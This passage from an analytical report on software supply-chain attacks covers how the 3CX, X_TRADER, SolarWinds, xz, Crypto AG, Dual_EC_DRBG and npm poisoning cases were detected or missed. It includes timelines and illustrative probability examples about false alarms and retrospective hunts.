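Huntress found that the hidden code waited seven days before contacting a server, and the security company Elastic warned that some users might see no alerts until then. 3CX had signed one of the poisoned files on 13 March, so copies of it could have become active from 20 March, just before SentinelOne's spike. Palo Alto Networks' product probably reacted earlier because it blocked the hidden code as soon as it tried to run. The connections on 6 March came too early to be from a Windows version released after 3 March, given the seven-day delay. They may have come from a poisoned Mac version that was already in use.

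Palo Alto Networks protected its customers by blocking the code early, but as a result it never obtained the next stage and could not say what the attackers meant to do. CrowdStrike saw the app contact the attackers' servers and install second-stage programs, and in a few cases it saw a person operating the victim's computer. Two days later it added that the format and encryption key of the app's messages matched those in a North Korean campaign from 7 March. This evidence was much harder to explain as a software quirk than a single blocked action was. Galea said that 3CX could understand the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike gave it the full details.

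Palo Alto Networks may have recognised the attack first. The company's promotional account, *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026), quotes a customer's complaint, "You demolished my call center", and says the company's researchers took almost a day to understand what their product had blocked, days before the public reports. But the account does not date that conclusion or mention any warning to 3CX, so CrowdStrike's report of 29 March is the earliest recognition with a firm date.

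### Why the alerts looked false

Galea said that such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps", which make telephone calls over the internet. These apps can trigger alerts because, like spyware, they run all day, stay connected to outside servers, use the microphone and often update themselves. Palo Alto Networks says that thousands of legitimate applications also load code into memory the way the poisoned app did. Ullrich, the research dean of the SANS Technology Institute, pointed out that Microsoft's antivirus product wrongly classified many links to the video-meeting service Zoom as malicious that same week.

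3CX's test on VirusTotal could not rule out malware in its app, because VirusTotal mainly runs antivirus scanners over a file, while SentinelOne's alert concerned what the app did on a customer's computer. New malware inside a signed program often passes such scanners, as the CCleaner backdoor did in 2017. Repeating the test a few days later added little, because the file was the same and no antivirus company had yet learned to recognise it.

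Customers had a pressing reason to disbelieve the alerts, because they needed their phones. Huntress found that organisations had received alerts with little explanation and then exempted the app from their security software to keep it working. After the attack became public, Huntress sent customers 2,783 incident reports about the app, but it did not automatically disconnect the affected computers from the network because that could have stopped customers' calls.

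### An invented example

Suppose software makers publish 100,000 signed releases in a year, and attackers have poisoned 10 of them. An endpoint detection product flags 9 of the 10 poisoned releases and about 1% of the clean ones. The makers then test the flagged releases with file scanners, which find nothing wrong with 8 of the 9 poisoned releases and 95% of the clean ones. Of the releases that pass this test, a second company's product flags 6 of the 8 poisoned ones and 3% of the clean ones.

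| Evidence | Poisoned releases | Clean releases | Chance that a release is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| One product raises an alarm | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| File scanners then find nothing | 8 | about 950 | 0.8% |
| A second product raises an alarm | 6 | about 29 | 17% |

A first alert makes it about 90 times more likely that a release has been compromised, but a software vendor that dismisses the alert as a false positive will still be right 99 times out of 100. A clean scan result barely changes the odds, because scanners also pass most compromised releases.

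The second product's alarm is much more informative only if the two products make different mistakes. If both flag the same unusual but harmless technique, the second might also flag half of the 950 clean releases, and the chance of an attack would then be only about 1.2%.

Believing that an alarm is probably false does not justify ignoring it. In this example, software makers would investigate about 112 alarms for each real attack they found. At $5,000 per investigation, that would cost $560,000, which is small compared with the damage a compromised update can do to thousands of companies. But most makers would pay for investigations and never find an attack, while their customers would get most of the benefit. BTW Media makes a similar point about suppliers' incentives.

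The alerts about 3CX went to several security companies, each of which saw only those from its own customers. The evidence in the SolarWinds case had been similarly scattered. 3CX could have asked whether products other than SentinelOne had flagged the same new version. It was also in the best position to compare the suspicious library with the one it had intended to ship.

### Back to a retired trading program

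3CX hired Mandiant to find out how the attackers had got in. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* reports that an employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer in 2022. Trading Technologies had made the program for professional futures traders and retired it in April 2020. The employee's installer came from Trading Technologies' website and had a valid signature, but it also installed a backdoor called VEILEDSIGNAL.

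Mandiant concluded that the attackers had used this backdoor to steal the employee's 3CX login. Two days after infecting the personal computer, they entered 3CX's network through its VPN, the connection that employees use to work remotely. They moved through the network with a publicly available tool, which they renamed MsMpEng.exe after a part of Microsoft's antivirus software. They eventually reached the build systems for both the Windows and Mac apps. Mandiant said it had never seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

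The poisoned X_TRADER spread far less widely than the 3CX app. Trading Technologies counted 97 people who had downloaded it between 1 November 2021 and 26 July 2022, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*. With so few copies, security companies had little chance of seeing the same strange behaviour on many machines. The 3CX employee's copy was on a personal computer, which the company's security staff may not have monitored.

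VEILEDSIGNAL's traffic was also easy to overlook because, in a network log, it could look like an X_TRADER user visiting Trading Technologies' website in an ordinary browser. The backdoor could insert its communication code into Chrome, Firefox or Edge, and it contacted a page on that website, according to Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe*.

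Google's threat researchers came close to finding the attack in February 2022, when they discovered that North Korean hackers had planted code on the Trading Technologies website to infect visitors. They evidently did not know that the site was also offering an installer containing malware. Trading Technologies had little reason to watch a program it had stopped developing. If the attackers used the company's build system, somebody might have noticed it producing a retired product, but how they built and signed the file is not known.

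### Trading Technologies' reply

Mandiant told Trading Technologies about its finding on 11 April 2023 and published it on 20 April. Trading Technologies replied that it had not had time to verify the claim. It said 3CX was neither its supplier nor its customer, and that it had no idea why a 3CX employee would have downloaded X_TRADER. It had given clients 18 months' notice before retiring the program, and said nobody had any reason to download it after that.

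An earlier version of the statement also said "with certainty" that this was not a supply-chain attack, but the company later removed that sentence, as TechTarget's *Mandiant* notes. The company had argued that it had no business relationship with 3CX. The attack did not require one, because the employee had trusted a signed program from its maker's website.

The company also said in its statement that it had stopped hosting X_TRADER after early 2020. The next day it acknowledged that the poisoned version had been on its site from November 2021 to August 2022. It told Zero Day that an investigation would be difficult because it had switched off everything that ran the old product. That may be why the date of the original break-in remains unknown.

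### The clocks for the two attacks

| Clock | X_TRADER | 3CX |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to discovery | unknown, at least 514 days | at least 88 days |
| Release to discovery | 514 to 526 days | 20 to 26 days on Windows, 57 to 87 days on Mac |
| Discovery to disclosure | 9 to 21 days | same day |

The X_TRADER figures start from the first known download, on 1 November 2021. Mandiant must have discovered the compromise between 30 March 2023, when 3CX announced that it had hired the firm, and 11 April. MITRE's account implies that the site began offering the poisoned installer later than Trading Technologies says, perhaps in spring 2022. That would shorten the time from release to discovery to about a year.

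The employee installed X_TRADER sometime in 2022, so the attackers could have entered 3CX's network anywhere from 88 days to almost 15 months before 29 March 2023, the end date for the 3CX figures. The security company Volexity found evidence suggesting that they had access by November 2022, according to ReversingLabs.

The range for the Mac app is based on Huntress's date of January 2023 for the first poisoned version. Mesazona also dates that version after 3 March, but 3CX's corrected list of 1 April shows that it shipped with an earlier update. Galea said the Mac app had only a couple of thousand users. Huntress suggests that the attack drew attention once it spread to Windows, where the app had many more users and security products were more common.

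If 3CX had recognised the attack on 22 March, the Windows compromise would have stayed hidden for 13 to 19 days. The following week mattered to customers because the malware's delay ended on more of their computers each day. The X_TRADER compromise might have stayed hidden much longer if the attackers had not used it to reach 3CX. The day after Mandiant published its findings, Symantec reported four more organisations with the poisoned program, two in the energy sector. They had been infected between September and November 2022, so the malware had been on their systems for roughly five to eight months.

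## What investigators found when they searched again

Symantec found more victims of the compromised X_TRADER software through a retrospective hunt, a search of old records for signs of a newly discovered attack. After the SolarWinds discovery in December 2020, investigators hunted for months and found the tool that had altered SolarWinds' builds, a backdoor that earlier investigators had missed, a certificate stolen from an email security company, and malware from an unrelated attacker.

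### Turning an indicator into a search

An indicator is a trace of an attack that investigators can look for elsewhere. The simplest is the digest of a malicious file. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020), published five days after FireEye's announcement, included a ready-made query with more than a dozen digests of the poisoned Orion component. Customers could run it over stored records of the code libraries their computers had loaded. Investigators can also look for a domain in network records, a distinctive piece of code in a file collection, or an unexpected step in a build log.

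A digest matches only exact copies of a file. A search for a piece of code also finds altered versions, but it can match harmless files. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of the tool that altered SolarWinds' builds, includes a rule that searches for the tool's encryption key. The same key appears in several popular video games, and CrowdStrike thought the attackers might have chosen it to make such searches impractical.

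Searching for attackers' behaviour can reveal compromises that a search for a known malicious file would miss. In January 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was investigating networks where somebody had misused login tokens in the way the SolarWinds attackers did, although nobody had identified an affected copy of Orion there. SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* describes how investigators started from one government body infected with ShadowPad in June 2024, looked for similar samples, and then used network records and telemetry to find more than 70 victims.

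A hunt can find only evidence that somebody recorded and kept, and that resembles the known attack closely enough to match. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) explains why the BRICKSTORM backdoor was hard to investigate for all three reasons. The attackers installed it on network appliances, which often send no logs to a central store. In many cases the victims had already deleted the logs that would have shown how the attackers got in. Yoder and colleagues never saw the same malware file or control domain at two victims, so an exact indicator from one victim did not help find the backdoor at another.

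One copy of BRICKSTORM had a timer that kept it from contacting its server until a date months ahead. The attackers installed it after the victim had begun investigating, so a search of network traffic before that date would have found nothing. In several other cases the attackers had deleted the malware, and investigators found it only in old backups. Yoder and colleagues therefore recommend looking for behaviour, such as an appliance connecting to an internet address that does not belong to its manufacturer. An organisation first needs a list of its devices, including any it forgot to retire.

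### SUNSPOT on the build server

SolarWinds brought in CrowdStrike and the consulting firm KPMG to find out how the backdoor got into Orion. David Nides, who worked on the case at KPMG, describes the search in *Working together*. His colleagues began with the stored source code, where attackers usually make their changes. They checked two years of it and found no malicious changes. The server that coordinated the builds also looked normal. They finally found SUNSPOT when they examined a machine that compiled the code.

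CrowdStrike's analysis explains why the first two searches found nothing. SUNSPOT checked every second whether the compiler was running and, if it was building Orion, replaced one source file with a version containing SUNBURST. It restored the original when the build finished. Before replacing the file, SUNSPOT also checked the file's hash against an expected value, because a failed build would have led SolarWinds' developers to investigate. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings around their code.

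The attackers had removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, but investigators later found a copy of SUNSPOT on a build server's disk. CrowdStrike does not explain whether the attackers overlooked it or specialists recovered a deleted file. Without that copy, investigators would have known that something had altered the builds but might not have learned how.

Investigators also found evidence in old releases. Microsoft identified an October 2019 trial run by the attackers from empty pieces of code in that month's version of Orion. Anyone reading that release at the time would have had little reason to suspect an attack. SolarWinds described the tool that began inserting SUNBURST in February 2020 as an updated version, which suggests that an earlier version had carried out the trial run.

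CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* reports that a detection model the company shipped in September 2019, about five months before SUNSPOT's build date, flagged the file with high confidence when tested later. SolarWinds had not used CrowdStrike's software before the attack. The result suggests that a security product might have caught SUNSPOT earlier, but CrowdStrike was testing its own product on a single file it already knew was malicious. If SolarWinds had been running the product, the attackers might have changed the file until the product no longer flagged it.

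### SUPERNOVA, from a different attacker

SUPERNOVA is a web shell, a program that an attacker puts on a web server to run commands through web requests. FireEye listed the file among its indicators on 13 December 2020, according to r-dube, and researchers at first thought it was another of the SolarWinds attackers' tools. Unit 42 came to doubt this because the file, unlike the compromised Orion component, had no digital signature. Microsoft thought a different attacker was probably responsible, according to CRN's *Microsoft*. FireEye agreed by 12 January.

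The security company Secureworks had already found the malware in November, while responding to a break-in. Secureworks reported in *SUPERNOVA Web Shell Deployment Linked to SPIRAL Threat Group* that the intruders had used a flaw in Orion to write it onto the victim's server. SolarWinds told Dark Reading that it had neither signed nor delivered the file and knew of one victim (*What We Know (and Don't Know) So Far About the 'Supernova' SolarWinds*). The SUPERNOVA attack was therefore an ordinary intrusion through a software flaw, not a supply-chain compromise.

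The November break-in also helped Secureworks understand one on the same network in August, which it had not been able to link to any known group. Both times, the intruders went to the same two servers, used the same three administrator accounts and stole passwords with an identical command. Their access went back as far as 2018, through a different company's product. In August they had also apparently installed Secureworks' monitoring software on one of their own computers, which then reported to Secureworks from an address in China. Sophos' *BRONZE SPIRAL* still attributes the group to China with only low confidence.

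It seems unlikely that so few infections are known because the attackers cleaned up other servers between 8 and 13 December, an explanation r-dube takes from a webcast. FireEye's announcement on 8 December did not mention Orion. In general, though, such cleanup is a real risk, because publishing indicators also tells attackers which traces to remove.

### SUNSHUTTLE and the file uploaded in August

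On 4 March 2021, FireEye and Microsoft published analyses of another backdoor that the SolarWinds attackers had used, which FireEye called SUNSHUTTLE and Microsoft called GoldMax. *Sunshuttle, the fourth malware allegedly linked to SolarWinds hack* (Paganini, 2021) reports that FireEye found it on a victim's system and in a public file collection. Microsoft's *GoldMax, GoldFinder, Sibot* (2021) reports finding it in some customers' networks, where it had gone undetected during the initial response to the attack.

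Somebody had uploaded a copy to VirusTotal on 13 August 2020, four months before SUNBURST was discovered. Krebs on Security (2021) looked through the same user's other uploads and found internal emails from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. The attackers had broken into that agency's email. Its technical staff had apparently found the file suspicious enough to check, but Krebs could not establish what they did next. The file was on VirusTotal for 203 days before the two companies published their findings, and security companies worldwide were looking for this group's tools during the last 81 of those days.

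Known indicators helped little because the attackers had tailored SUNSHUTTLE to each victim. Every copy had its own encryption key and command codes. The malware ran as a scheduled task named after software the victim already used, and mixed its messages with harmless web requests. Its operators often bought domains from resellers, so registration records made them look long established.

In April, CISA (2021) reported another web shell on a network where SUNSHUTTLE was still active. The intruders could have used the shell to return after the victim removed SUNSHUTTLE. In May, Microsoft's *Breaking down NOBELIUM's latest early-stage toolset* (2021) described a program from the same group that ran its payloads only in memory, so some of them may never be found.

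### The Mimecast certificate

Mimecast, an email security company, learned of its break-in from Microsoft in January 2021. Mimecast (2021) explains that its customers used a certificate to let its products connect to their Microsoft email accounts. Microsoft detected the intruders because they were using this genuine certificate from internet addresses that were not Mimecast's. They had used it to reach a "low single-digit number" of customers.

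According to The Record, Mimecast made its first public statement on 12 January and confirmed the link to SolarWinds on 26 January. Mandiant helped Mimecast trace the intrusion to SUNBURST in a copy of Orion that Mimecast had previously used. Investigators then found that the attackers had created other ways into the same part of the network and had downloaded some of the company's source code. Until Microsoft contacted it, Mimecast was one of thousands of organisations that had the backdoor but did not know whether anyone had used it.

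| Find | Who found it | Evidence | How long it had existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUNSPOT | KPMG and CrowdStrike, with SolarWinds | File on a build server | at most 323 days |
| SUPERNOVA | Secureworks at a victim, FireEye in its own investigation | Files and commands on Orion servers | seven or eight months |
| SUNSHUTTLE | FireEye and Microsoft | Victims' systems and a public file collection | up to about nine months |
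| Mimecast certificate theft | Microsoft | Connections from unfamiliar addresses | unknown, at most 294 days |

The ages of SUNSPOT and SUPERNOVA are measured from the build dates stored in their files, which an attacker can falsify. SUNSPOT's age runs to 8 January 2021, the date on CrowdStrike's detection rules. SUPERNOVA's runs from 24 March 2020, the build date CISA gives, to Secureworks' November case, though it had probably been on that victim's server for a much shorter time. Microsoft thought SUNSHUTTLE might have been on some systems since June 2020. Mimecast gives no date for the theft, but the attackers could not have got in through SUNBURST before late March.

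### Searches after xz

After Andres Freund found the xz backdoor in March 2024, developers had a different kind of indicator to look for. A helpful stranger, supported by unknown accounts, had pressed a tired maintainer for control. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported in April that it had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders asked it to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities in a popular project and to make them maintainers, although they had done little work on the project. The foundation refused, and it warned the leaders of two outside projects where it had recognised the same pattern.

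These reports suggest that xz was not the only project somebody had tried to take over this way. They do not show that the same group was responsible, and some pushy volunteers have no malicious intent. Investigators looking for social pressure also have no test equivalent to matching a file's digest.

Jia Tan's other contributions were easier to check, since open-source projects keep a record of every change. The odd-looking change from November 2021 was in libarchive, another compression project, where it had removed a safeguard from the code that displays error messages. The maintainers restored the safeguard more than two years later. In xz itself, Lasse Collin found a stray dot that Jia Tan had added to a build file. The dot stopped a small test program for a Linux security feature from compiling, so the build left the feature out even when it was available. Reviewers had seen no reason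 to question either change until Jia Tan was exposed as an attacker.

The backdoor was well known and simple to search for once its code was public. Even so, the security company Binarly reported in August 2025, more than 16 months later, that dozens of Docker container images on the public store Docker Hub still included it. Some were old Debian images, which Debian kept available as historical records, and others had inherited the backdoor because their makers had built on those. The practical danger was small, since an attacker would have needed the original secret key and a container that accepted remote logins.

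### How much an empty search proves

Suppose an organisation has a 10% chance of having been compromised. If it was, there is an 80% chance that its systems recorded a trace, a 50% chance that it kept that record, and a 75% chance that the trace resembles the known attack closely enough to match. A hunt would then find a real compromise 30% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). If it finds nothing, and assuming no false alarms, the chance that the organisation was compromised is still

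0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2%.

If the organisation had kept all its records, the hunt would find 60% of compromises, and an empty result would reduce the chance of a compromise to 4.3%. An empty result from a search that finds 95% would reduce it to 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why finding nothing means little unless the investigators say which records they had.

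KPMG correctly found two years of source code to be clean. This was good evidence that nobody had altered the stored code, but it didn't show whether anyone had altered the builds. Mimecast's later check was more informative because the company examined its source code and also verified that nobody had tampered with the programs it distributed.

The successful hunts are stronger evidence, because they prove that other tools and intrusions had gone unrecognised in the networks of governments and security companies. They are not a reliable basis for estimating how many more there were, because investigators had concentrated on one product and one group of attackers. SUPERNOVA was found largely because so many people were suddenly examining Orion servers, and few other products have had that much attention.

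## Subversions revealed by leaks, insiders and journalists

From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The agencies weakened many of the machines so they could read governments' encrypted messages. In February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation, using the agencies' internal histories. Customers had found weak encryption as early as 1976, and a former salesman accused the company on television in 1994, but Crypto AG explained away the suspicions each time.

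Leaked documents revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) altered network equipment on its way to customers and subverted a standard for generating random numbers. Bloomberg's 2018 report of spy chips on server boards is still unconfirmed.

### A supplier owned by the attackers

*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reports that the CIA and the BND paid about $5.75 million for Crypto AG. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

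Security staff at SolarWinds or 3CX could in principle have caught the intruders, but Crypto AG had none, and a machine built exactly to the company's design was still weak. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* explains that the backdoor was usually just an encryption method that the agencies could break with enough computing power.

Suppose a machine seems to offer an astronomical number of possible keys, but a flaw in its design leaves an eavesdropper only a trillion to try. A computer that tests ten million keys a second will find the right one within about 28 hours. The encrypted message still looks like random letters, so a customer who checks only for visible patterns will find nothing wrong. According to the BND's history, the weaknesses had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as mistakes if anyone found them.

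Some customers found the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines. In 1976 Italy and Egypt complained about the encryption in one model, and in 1978 Yugoslav officials showed visiting company staff how to break another. Argentina's navy found a weakness in a third in 1979. The company typically supplied an improved version that addressed the customer's complaint but that the NSA could still break with more computing power.

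The company's engineers came closer to the truth. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, strengthened the machines that Syria used, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. His colleague Jürg Spörndli worked out that anyone who knew 100 characters of a message's original text could break the encryption of the company's main product line. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an encryption method that the NSA feared it could not break. Managers noticed only after the factory had built 50 machines that used it, and they sold those machines to banks.

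The agencies then recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whose reputation discouraged employees and customers from arguing. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. Widman told its officials that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that their main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying Crypto AG equipment.

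### The salesman and the newspapers

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the weakened machines, and held him for nine months. Miller writes that Iran was acting on old suspicions about its equipment. But according to Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler*, the Iranians never mentioned rigged machines and probably wanted to exchange him for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Iran resumed buying from Crypto AG almost immediately, which fits the second explanation better.

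The arrest exposed the company mainly because the interrogations made Bühler suspicious of his employer, and he began talking to the press. Crypto AG fired him in March 1993. A week later he found a telephone number that a journalist had slipped into his pocket at the airport. He called it and reached Frutiger.

Both men appeared in a television programme broadcast in Switzerland and Austria in March 1994, Frutiger only as a silhouette. The programme correctly reported that German and American intelligence had manipulated the machines, but Crypto AG's chief executive appeared on it and denied everything. A book published at the same time made sensational claims without evidence, such as that the death of the founder's son was suspicious, which made the accurate parts easier to dismiss.

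Swiss federal police had quietly examined some of the machines after Frutiger complained in 1977. They found that the encryption was not what it should have been, but did not think this was enough to go to court. They investigated again after Bühler's accusations and closed the case in December 1994. Crypto Museum reports that a Swiss military intelligence official had told the CIA he could ensure that any examination found no manipulation. A Swiss parliamentary committee later found no evidence that the government had improperly influenced the police, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Both accounts may be true if the official never needed to act on his offer.

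The same committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information about the company's owners from autumn 1993, more than 26 years before the press published the full story. The service kept this from ministers and used what it learned to read other countries' messages. Even in 2019, after its new director had ordered a review, the service played down the importance of the case, according to the committee's report, GPDel (2020).

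In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA staff had advised Crypto AG under cover in the 1970s. Its evidence included the minutes of a 1975 meeting, which listed an NSA cryptographer by name. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995) records that the company called the story "pure invention" and "old hearsay". According to Miller, at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts during these years.

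### Why most customers stayed

Customers who wanted to leave Crypto AG had few safe alternatives. Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other manufacturers that Western agencies owned or controlled to some degree. Egypt switched to an Austrian company that was also on the list. The main exception was the Swiss company Gretag, and Crypto AG's owners spread false stories about Gretag's products.

Many governments also lacked the experts to judge an encryption method, and replacing the machines in every embassy would have been slow and expensive. Miller adds that some customers never got round to replacing them. The Soviet Union and China, which suspected Crypto AG's Western connections, never bought its machines.

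Technical inspection repeatedly found the weaknesses. The Swiss government inspected the machines it bought and sometimes influenced their design, and the parliamentary committee concluded that Crypto AG had never sold the government weak machines. But another Swiss company, Omnisec, did. Inspection could not show who had ordered a weakness, and customers could not easily tell a deliberate flaw from poor engineering.

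Two leaked histories supplied the missing evidence: a 96-page CIA account from 2004 and a BND oral history from 2008. American and German officials did not dispute that they were genuine, and the Swiss committee confirmed the CIA document's authenticity with information from the Swiss intelligence service. The CIA had already sold off the company's assets in 2018.

### Equipment altered in transit

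In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. On 29 December Der Spiegel reported that the NSA intercepted deliveries of computer equipment (Associated Press, 2013). The agency diverted the packages to secret workshops, where staff added malware or extra hardware before sending them on, according to Computerworld's *NSA intercepts computer deliveries to plant spyware*.

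The NSA internal newsletter item *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) describes the same method for servers and routers. It became public in May 2014, along with photographs of NSA employees opening a Cisco box. Schneier's *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (2013) quotes Der Spiegel as saying that nothing in its documents suggested the manufacturers had helped or even known.

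The leak exposed a method but identified hardly any altered devices. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* says that the leaked material named no specific products, techniques or new vulnerabilities. Cisco therefore could not tell customers what to look for. It later shipped some equipment to false addresses to prevent interception (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*).

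Factory checks could not have found these implants, because the NSA added them after the equipment had left the factory. To find one, a customer would have had to compare the device's parts and built-in software with those of a device known to be clean. The device's own report of its software would not be enough, since an implant could falsify it.

Monitoring network traffic might have revealed an implant, but only at the right time. The newsletter item mentions one that first contacted the NSA after several months, so a defender who watched a new router closely for its first few weeks would have seen nothing.

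### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption uses secret keys made from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US standards institute NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers.

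The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It takes its next output from the point *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. At a conference in August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out what would happen if somebody knew a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person could recover *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *e*:

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

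This gives the generator's next secret number, from which an attacker can compute all later output. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Outsiders cannot feasibly calculate *e* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the points could have picked *e* first and calculated *P* from it. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone had done this, and they had no way to check.

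In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had engineered a weakness in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator. NIST quickly advised against using the generator and later removed it from its standard for such generators.

Inspection worked much faster for Dual_EC_DRBG than for Crypto AG because independent cryptographers could study its public design. They found a possible backdoor but could not tell whether anyone had the secret needed to use it. Users who waited for proof of the NSA's intentions waited six more years, but the possibility was a good enough reason to avoid Dual_EC_DRBG, particularly as the standard offered three other methods.

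### The disputed Supermicro chips

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. According to the passage quoted in Firmware Security's *Bloomberg* (2018), the chips had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. Unlike the NSA's interceptions, the alleged tampering took place during manufacture.

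The companies denied the story, as did the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Bloomberg stood by it. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the attack plausible but did not believe the report. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) argued that if such chips existed in large numbers, somebody would already have published a photograph of one. He also thought spies had easier and less conspicuous ways to add a backdoor.

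Bloomberg later published a longer report. Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* quotes its claim that 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials knew of a federal investigation into Supermicro's products. An investigation is evidence that officials were suspicious, but it does not establish that anyone found a chip, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

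The denials do not disprove the claims about Supermicro's boards, since Crypto AG also denied reports that were true. But the public evidence against the boards comes mostly from unnamed officials, and it is weaker than the evidence against Crypto AG was even in 1995. By then, several Crypto AG customers had broken the encryption themselves, former employees could describe what they had worked on, and the Baltimore Sun had the minutes of a meeting.

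Physical inspection could confirm Bloomberg's story much more easily than it could refute it. One altered board, examined by independent laboratories, would be strong evidence. A thousand clean boards would make widespread tampering unlikely, but the attackers might have altered only a few boards for particular customers. Schneier's argument about the missing photograph is similarly strong against an attack on dozens of companies, as Bloomberg described, but much weaker against a very selective one.

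### Years and decades

| Case | Clock | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, to the public accusation | Entry to discovery | June 1970 | March 1994 | almost 24 years |
| Crypto AG, to the full exposure | Entry to disclosure | June 1970 | February 2020 | almost 50 years |
| Equipment interception | First known use to disclosure | by June 2010 | December 2013 | at least 3½ years |
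| Dual_EC_DRBG, to the public suspicion | Release to first warning | 2006 | August 2007 | about 1 year |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, to the report on the NSA | Release to disclosure | 2006 | September 2013 | about 7 years |

For Crypto AG, "entry" means the purchase of the company. Its founder had cooperated informally with American codebreakers since the early 1950s, so the full operation arguably lasted closer to 70 years. Customers' complaints in the 1970s count as missed signs because the customers recognised a weakness but not a deliberate compromise. Supermicro has no row because nobody has established that a compromise occurred.

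The figure for intercepted equipment measures how long the method stayed secret. The dwell time of each altered router is unknown, and some may have stayed in use until their owners threw them away.

All three confirmed operations would have been missing from security companies' incident reports, which mostly begin with an alert or a customer's request for help. An eavesdropper who records encrypted radio messages and breaks them elsewhere never enters the victim's network, so endpoint detection raises no alert and investigators have no malware to analyse. Leaving such cases out makes supply-chain compromises look shorter-lived than they are.

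Leaks are biased towards exposing organisations that keep detailed records and employ people willing to pass them on. All three confirmed cases involve American agencies, but that is little evidence of how often other countries do the same. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, which also drew on classified documents, concluded that Chinese hardware tampering was a real danger, even though Bloomberg's story remained in dispute.

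## Poisoned packages and updates that lasted minutes, hours or years

Crypto AG's customers used weakened cipher machines for decades, but when attackers poison a popular package in a public registry such as npm, defenders often notice within hours, because security companies scan new releases as they appear and many computers install them. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that SolarWinds and 3CX have long shaped how the industry thinks about supply-chain compromise, but that Google's researchers have since tracked a growing number of attacks through open-source repositories.

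Other cases lasted much longer. Some little-used npm packages stayed malicious for about two years. At AOMEI, a maker of backup software, attackers repeatedly poisoned updates over a period of months, for only minutes at a time.

### How scanners and build monitors compare releases

A scanning service downloads each new version of a package soon after publication, unpacks it and compares its files with those of the previous version. It looks for changes that attackers often need but that are rare in routine updates, such as a script that runs automatically during installation, an unfamiliar dependency, a long block of scrambled code or a connection to a new internet address. If enough of these appear together, the service alerts an analyst.

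A scanner can also compare a package with its public source code. Node.js Security (2025) reports that a poisoned version of the npm package debug did not match the project's repository, which suggested that somebody had published it directly to the registry. Comparison also works on finished programs. After attackers tampered with the text editor EmEditor in December 2025, ReversingLabs compared installers and found the installation steps the attackers had overwritten.

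A build monitor records which programs run during a build and which addresses they contact, then compares the records with those from earlier builds. Suppose a project's last 200 builds contacted only npm and GitHub, and the next one also contacts an unknown server. The monitor can raise an alarm even if nobody can decipher the code responsible.

Attackers know what scanners look for. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that avoided installation scripts and hid its malicious code in functions that run when a program uses the package. It had logged millions of downloads. Comparing a package with earlier versions also doesn't help if it was malicious from its first release.

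Malware scanners can miss even code that researchers already know. Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, self-spreading programs that steal developers' npm credentials and use them to poison more packages. According to Aikido's *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later*, somebody republished a known copy to npm after 111 days, and it got past the malware scanning.

### chalk and debug

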